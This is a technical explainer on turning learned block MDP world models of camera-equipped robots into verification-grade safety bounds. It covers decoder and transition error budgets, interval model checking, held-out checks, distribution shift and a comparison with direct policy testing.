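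A learned block MDP is an attractive world model because it has few enough states for a model checker to go through. Supporting a safety claim requires a verification-grade guarantee, meaning a numerical bound on the probability of a specified failure that holds for every policy in a stated class under checkable assumptions. Block MDP theory can provide a bound that covers a large class of policies, but checking the assumptions is harder.

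The class can't include every policy if some policies are dangerous, such as one that drives a robot down the stairs. But a designer can add a shield, a filter that blocks certain actions in certain states, and make the claim about every policy that runs behind the shield. The claim would then cover policies that nobody has trained yet. The shield has no direct access to the latent state, so it has to rely on the decoder's estimate of it.

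### From three errors to one bound

Suppose a learner has produced a decoder and a table of transition probabilities $\hat T$, with three kinds of error:

- In every latent state, the decoder misreads at most a fraction $\epsilon_f$ of the observations.
- For every state and action, the absolute errors in the transition probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon_p$.
- The learner may have missed some states, but no policy reaches any one of them with probability above $\varepsilon$, so the chance of entering any of them is at most $S\varepsilon$.

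For any policy behind the shield, the real failure probability $p$ and the probability $\hat p$ in the learned model then satisfy

$$|p - \hat p| \le H\left(\epsilon_f + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2}\right) + S\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses a coupling: it runs two random processes side by side so that they agree as often as possible. One is the real environment. The other is an imaginary environment whose transitions follow $\hat T$ and whose shield has access to the true state. Both start in the same state, and while their states agree, the policy receives the same image in both. It then proposes the same action in both, and the two shields treat that action the same way unless the decoder maps the image to the wrong state, which happens with probability at most $\epsilon_f$.

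The next states can also differ. If the true probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 and the learned ones are 0.88 and 0.12, the absolute errors add up to 0.04, but the two environments can move to the same state 98% of the time. In general, they separate with probability at most $\epsilon_p/2$ at each step, because the total excess equals the total shortfall and the sum of errors counts both. If the two runs never separate, they either both fail or both avoid failure, so adding up these chances over $H$ steps, plus the chance of entering a missing state, gives the bound.

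Du and colleagues have $2H\epsilon_f$ where this argument has $H\epsilon_f$ because their proof adds two gaps, each between 0 and $H\epsilon_f$. Only the difference between the gaps matters, and it is at most $H\epsilon_f$.

PCID's theorem provides $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_p$, but only if every state is reasonably easy to reach. MusIK (Mhammedi and colleagues) doesn't require that condition, but its main theorem guarantees a policy cover, not an accurate decoder or transition table. A designer who wants all three numbers would have to combine methods or measure the errors separately.

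### Why the bound covers untested policies

A policy may react to any pixel and remember every earlier image, while the model checker considers only policies that see the latent state. This is enough because the environment draws each image afresh from the current state. Averaged over images, a policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_x q(x \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid x).$$

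Given the latent state, the remaining details of the image are random. They can influence the action but contain no further information about what will happen next. A policy with memory may also base its action probabilities on earlier states and actions. In a known MDP, however, neither randomness nor memory can raise the failure probability above the maximum achievable by a deterministic policy that sees only the current state and the number of steps left. The model checker's worst case therefore covers policies that use image details or memory, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible images.

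This argument fails if the image reveals something relevant that the latent state omits. Suppose the floor is wet 2% of the time, and a robot slips on half of its turns on a wet floor but never on a dry one. If the latent state omits wetness, the table gives every turn a 1% chance of a slip, which is correct on average. But a policy that turns only when the floor looks shiny slips on half of its turns, 50 times the rate the model predicts for any policy.

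### One hundred steps and a tolerance of 0.001

For $H = 100$, keeping the total error below 0.001 requires

$$100\,\epsilon_f + 50\,\epsilon_p + S\varepsilon \le 0.001.$$

The table shows two ways to divide the budget for a lock with 100 levels and three states per level, so $S = 300$. The last two rows give the amount of data needed to confirm the errors at 95% confidence, for one state or one state-action pair at a time.

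| | Equal shares | 90% for transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder error $\epsilon_f$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Transition error $\epsilon_p$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Threshold for missing states $\varepsilon$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Labelled images per state, all decoded correctly | 900,000 | 6 million |
| Tries per state and action | 215 billion | 30 billion |

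Transitions should get most of the budget because the number of tries grows as $1/\epsilon_p^2$, while the number of images grows as $1/\epsilon_f$. Even so, a simulator that makes a million tries per second would need more than a year to cover the lock's 1,200 state-action pairs. A robot that makes one try per second would need about 950 years for a single pair.

Deterministic transitions take far fewer samples to confirm. If an action leads to the same next state 900,000 times in a row, that is enough for the equal-shares column.

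PCID can't divide the error budget freely between decoding and transitions, because incorrectly decoded states also corrupt its transition counts. The proof by Du and colleagues requires the decoder error $\epsilon_f$ to be at most $\epsilon_p\,\mu_{\min}/(10M^2)$, where $\epsilon_p$ is the transition error and $M$ is the number of states per level. With three states per level and $\mu_{\min} = 0.9$, the decoder error can be at most 1% of the transition error.

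### Intervals instead of a single error

The bound treats every transition error as if it could cause a failure. A model checker can avoid much of this pessimism by working with an interval for each transition probability. It looks for the policy and the probabilities within these intervals that make failure most likely, while requiring the probabilities for each state and action to add up to 1.

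In the earlier example of a robot in a corridor near the stairs, the exact chance of falling before it docks is 2.4%. Suppose an engineer records 10,000 moves from each place, and the recorded proportions exactly match the true ones: 0.1 from the corridor to the edge, 0.2 from the corridor to the dock and 0.05 for falls from the edge. Intervals with a joint confidence of 95% are roughly 0.093–0.107, 0.190–0.210 and 0.045–0.055, which put the chance of falling between 2.0% and 3.0%. With the same amount of data, $\epsilon_p$ is about 0.03, so the general formula for 100 steps allows an error of 1.5, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

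In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use intervals for systems whose true state is available during testing. They divide the states into cells and count how often the vision system reports each possible estimate in each cell. The Clopper–Pearson method, which makes no large-sample approximation, turns these counts into intervals. The controller and physical dynamics are known, so they can work out which cells the system may enter next. PRISM or Storm then computes the lowest probability of meeting the requirement.

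At a chosen confidence level over the data, the system is guaranteed to be safe with at least the computed probability. The model assumes that the environment draws new visual conditions at every step, much like a block MDP.

In a learned block MDP, the counts come from decoded states, and Clopper–Pearson intervals don't account for wrong labels. Suppose a state accounts for 1% of the data and the decoder misreads 0.1% of all images. If every misread image gets this state's label, about 9% of the visits recorded for it belong to other states. Each transition probability could then be off by about 0.09, far more than the sampling error in the corridor example. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. To be safe, the engineer has to widen the intervals, which requires a reliable estimate of $\epsilon_f$.

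A vision system can also report a set of possible states instead of a single one, as in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). It is infeasible to model mathematically how states produce observations, so the paper models observation and perception together. For each true state, the combined model gives a probability distribution over the sets that the vision system might report. A model checker can then analyse the whole system, including a shield that uses the reported set to decide which actions to allow.

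### Which assumptions can held-out data check?

If fresh data show that $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_p$ are small in every state, the bound holds however the learner found the decoder, so a designer doesn't have to rely on the theorem behind the learning algorithm. Realizability and the very large published sample bounds then matter only for predicting whether training will succeed.

| Assumption | Possible check | What the check can miss |
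|---|---|---|
| Small transition error | Repeat every action in every decoded state | Errors caused by wrong labels |
| Small decoder error | Compare with true states from a simulator or extra sensors | Conditions absent from the test |
| Decodability and fresh observations | Test whether image details or earlier images improve predictions | Patterns too complex for the predictor |
| Complete list of states | Explore with a policy cover | States below the reachability threshold |
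| Emissions that stay the same after deployment | None before deployment | Any later change |

Steier recommends that designers who rely on a theorem for linear models fit value functions to data from random actions, then check on held-out data whether the prediction errors grow with the horizon. If the errors grow, the model class is too simple. But passing this test proves little in an environment like the lock, where random actions almost never reach the good states at later levels.

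Measuring the decoder error normally requires labels, which the learner didn't have. A partial check is possible if the robot can stay in one state while the camera takes two fresh images. If the decoder misreads a fraction $e$ of the state's images, with $e$ below one half, its two answers differ in at least $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs. A disagreement rate of 0.2% therefore limits $e$ to about 0.1%. However, a decoder that always gives two different states the same label passes this test perfectly.

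Experiments with real cameras suggest that current models are far from the required accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested how well their models predicted overheating wax over 16 steps. Their results imply that even the model with an infrared camera missed about 20% of the unsafe cases. The lock example requires a decoder error $\epsilon_f$ of a few in a million, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 20% is a prediction error.

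### New lighting and chosen images

Held-out images usually come from the same conditions as the training images. If the lighting changes after deployment, the emission distribution changes and the measured $\epsilon_f$ no longer applies. Suppose the decoder misreads 1% of images at dusk. Over 100 steps, $H\epsilon_f$ is 1 and the bound is useless. If the errors are independent, 63% of episodes contain at least one error.

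The transition probabilities may still be correct, since dusk doesn't necessarily change how the robot moves. If they are, a claim that covers every possible action, without a shield, would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the decoder at run time. But such a claim is possible only where no sequence of actions is too dangerous.

To handle new conditions, Peper and colleagues collect labelled data under those conditions. For each cell, they compute the probability that the new error rates lie within the original intervals, then use the median over all cells as the overall confidence. They chose the median because a few cells with little data could make the minimum misleadingly low. But the median can be high even if the vision system has become unreliable in nearly half of the cells, including those next to a hazard.

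The minimum isn't strict enough either, because the safety proof needs all the intervals to hold at once. The mountain car example has about 1,000 cells. If each has a 99.9% chance of staying within its intervals, and the cells are independent, the chance that they all do is only about 37%.

Deliberately chosen images can do more harm than new lighting. An error of $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ means that the decoder misreads about one image in 300,000, averaged over the images that the state normally produces. Someone who finds one such image can print it and hold it in front of the camera at every step, raising the error rate to 100%. Testing on random images only estimates how often errors normally occur, so it can't rule out this attack. Ruling it out would require a proof that covers every image an attacker could show.

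### Hazards inside a merged state

Suppose a robot arm passes either 1 centimetre or 10 centimetres from a person's hand, and the distance has no effect on anything the camera sees later. A learner that groups images by their transitions may merge the two cases. The merged model can predict all later states perfectly, with $\epsilon_p = 0$, but it has no state for "too close", so the model checker can't compute the probability that the arm comes too close.

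Kim and colleagues call such missing quantities unknown unknowns. If a designer lists temperature as a state variable by hand, the robot can at least track its uncertainty about a temperature it can't see, but a learned state may not include temperature at all.

Labelling a sample of images from each learned state can reveal some of these hazards. If 1,000 images contain none, the hazardous share is below 0.3% at 95% confidence, but only for the policy that collected the images. Another policy might land in the hazardous part every time it reaches the merged state. If PCID merged two states because their backward vectors are identical, every policy enters them in the same ratio, so this can't happen. The risk remains if PCID merged them because it used too few clusters.

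Delgrange and colleagues' encoder avoids the problem because it preserves safety labels. But when a robot sees only images, a hazard detector supplies those labels, so the safety claim depends on the detector's accuracy.

### Compared with testing one policy

The model's greatest advantage is that an engineer can use it to bound the chance of a rare event from data on common ones. Suppose a robot falls only if it slips on three turns in a row, and each turn has an independent 1% chance of a slip, so the chance of a fall is one in a million. If the engineer tries each turn 10,000 times and sees 100 slips each time, the upper ends of the three confidence intervals multiply to about two in a million. Confirming the same limit by running whole episodes would take about 1.5 million without a fall. The engineer can also reuse the transition data for a new controller, whereas the bound of Delgrange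 and colleagues applies only to the policy whose errors they measured.

But the calculation requires the latent state to include everything that links the three slips. In the earlier wet-floor example, the robot still has a 1% chance of slipping on each turn. If the floor stays wet for the whole episode, though, the robot slips three times in $0.02 \times 0.5^3 = 0.25\%$ of episodes, more than 1,000 times the bound of two in a million. Testing each turn separately would not reveal the problem.

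Direct testing would probably reveal it. About 3,000 episodes without a failure are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a fixed policy fails in less than 0.1% of episodes. If the true rate is 0.25%, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 episodes is less than one in 1,000. The test requires conditions that match those after deployment and a reliable way to recognize failures, but it doesn't require a decoder, a list of states or decodability. The result applies only to the tested policy.

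Another alternative is the conformal method of Nath and colleagues, which needs at least 99,999 held-out transitions for 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.001, while the block MDP bound needs billions of tries per state-action pair. But the conformal guarantee still depends on exchangeability and a separate safety classifier.

An engineer with one finished controller and a tolerance of 0.1% should therefore test it directly. A learned block MDP is more useful if the controller will keep changing or if the failure is too rare to test for. To check the decoder, the engineer still needs access to the true states during testing, for example from a simulator or extra sensors.
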